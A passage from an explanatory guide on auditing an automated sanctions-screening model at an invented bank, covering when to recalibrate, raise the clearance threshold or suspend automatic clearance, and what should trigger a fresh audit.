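### Recalibration, a higher threshold or suspension

| What the auditor finds | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The ranking is sound, the scores are wrong by a stable amount, and there are enough errors to measure it | Recalibrate, then test on new cases |
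| Errors are concentrated just above the threshold | Raise the threshold |
| Errors are concentrated in a group that the bank can identify in advance | Send that group to analysts |
| Errors are too common even at the highest scores, or have a cause that could affect many customers at once | Suspend automatic clearance |
| Logs are incomplete, or replayed scores do not match them | Suspend until the bank can explain why |

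The invented bank's sample contains too few errors to recalibrate the scores. If the auditor multiplied every stated error rate by 5.7, a score of 0.9998 would become 0.9989 and fall below the threshold, so every alert in that group would go to an analyst. If the auditor instead used 1.6, the lower end of the interval, the score would become 0.9997 and the group would stay cleared. To estimate the factor to within about 50%, the auditor would need about 16 errors, which would take about 8,000 reviews at this sample's error rate.

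A higher threshold is easier to justify. For any factor between 1.6 and 15, a score of 0.9992 becomes 0.9987 or less, which is below 0.999. The bank can therefore raise its threshold to 0.9995 without knowing exactly how overconfident the model is.

Suspending automatic clearance would cost $160,000 a quarter and delay thousands of innocent customers. The one error found in the 0.9998 group doesn't justify suspension on cost grounds. Suspension would be justified if, for example, the replays showed that a faulty update had stopped the model from reading dates of birth, because the model could then miss hundreds of matches in the next quarter.

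The bank should act on the four confirmed matches at once, since its legal duties do not depend on a confidence interval. It should also review the 1,050 unchecked past clearances that fall under either of the new rules. Reviewing each one once would cost $21,000. According to the estimate, all six or seven of the matches still missing are among these alerts.

The new rules would have sent all four errors to analysts. But the auditor chose those rules after seeing where the errors were, so the bank needs a fresh sample of the alerts it still clears.

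The auditor's report should give the estimate with its interval, the number of undecided cases, the reviewers' detection rate, and the payment types the system never scored. A report that said only "99.9% of clearances were correct" would be accurate for this bank, but it would omit that the system missed about five times as many listed people as its scores implied.

### When to audit again

Between audits, the bank can review 500 automatic clearances a month. If the stated confidence of 0.9998 is accurate, it should find an error in about one month in ten. Two errors in the same month would occur by chance about once in 200 months, so they should trigger a new audit. This rule would almost certainly catch a sudden rise in the error rate to 1%. It would usually miss a rise to 0.1%, which produces two errors in a month only 9% of the time.

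A running total detects smaller changes better. Over a year, the bank reviews 6,000 clearances and should find about 1.2 errors. If it starts a new audit when the year's total reaches four, a calibrated model will trigger one in about 3% of years, and a model with an error rate of 0.1% will trigger one in 85%.

Some events should trigger an audit before any errors appear, including a new model version or prompt, a change to the name search, a large addition to the sanctions lists, and a marked change in the share of alerts that clear automatically. A new payment product should also trigger one, even if the model has not changed. TD Bank began offering Zelle in April 2017 and put none of those payments through its monitoring system until March 2020.
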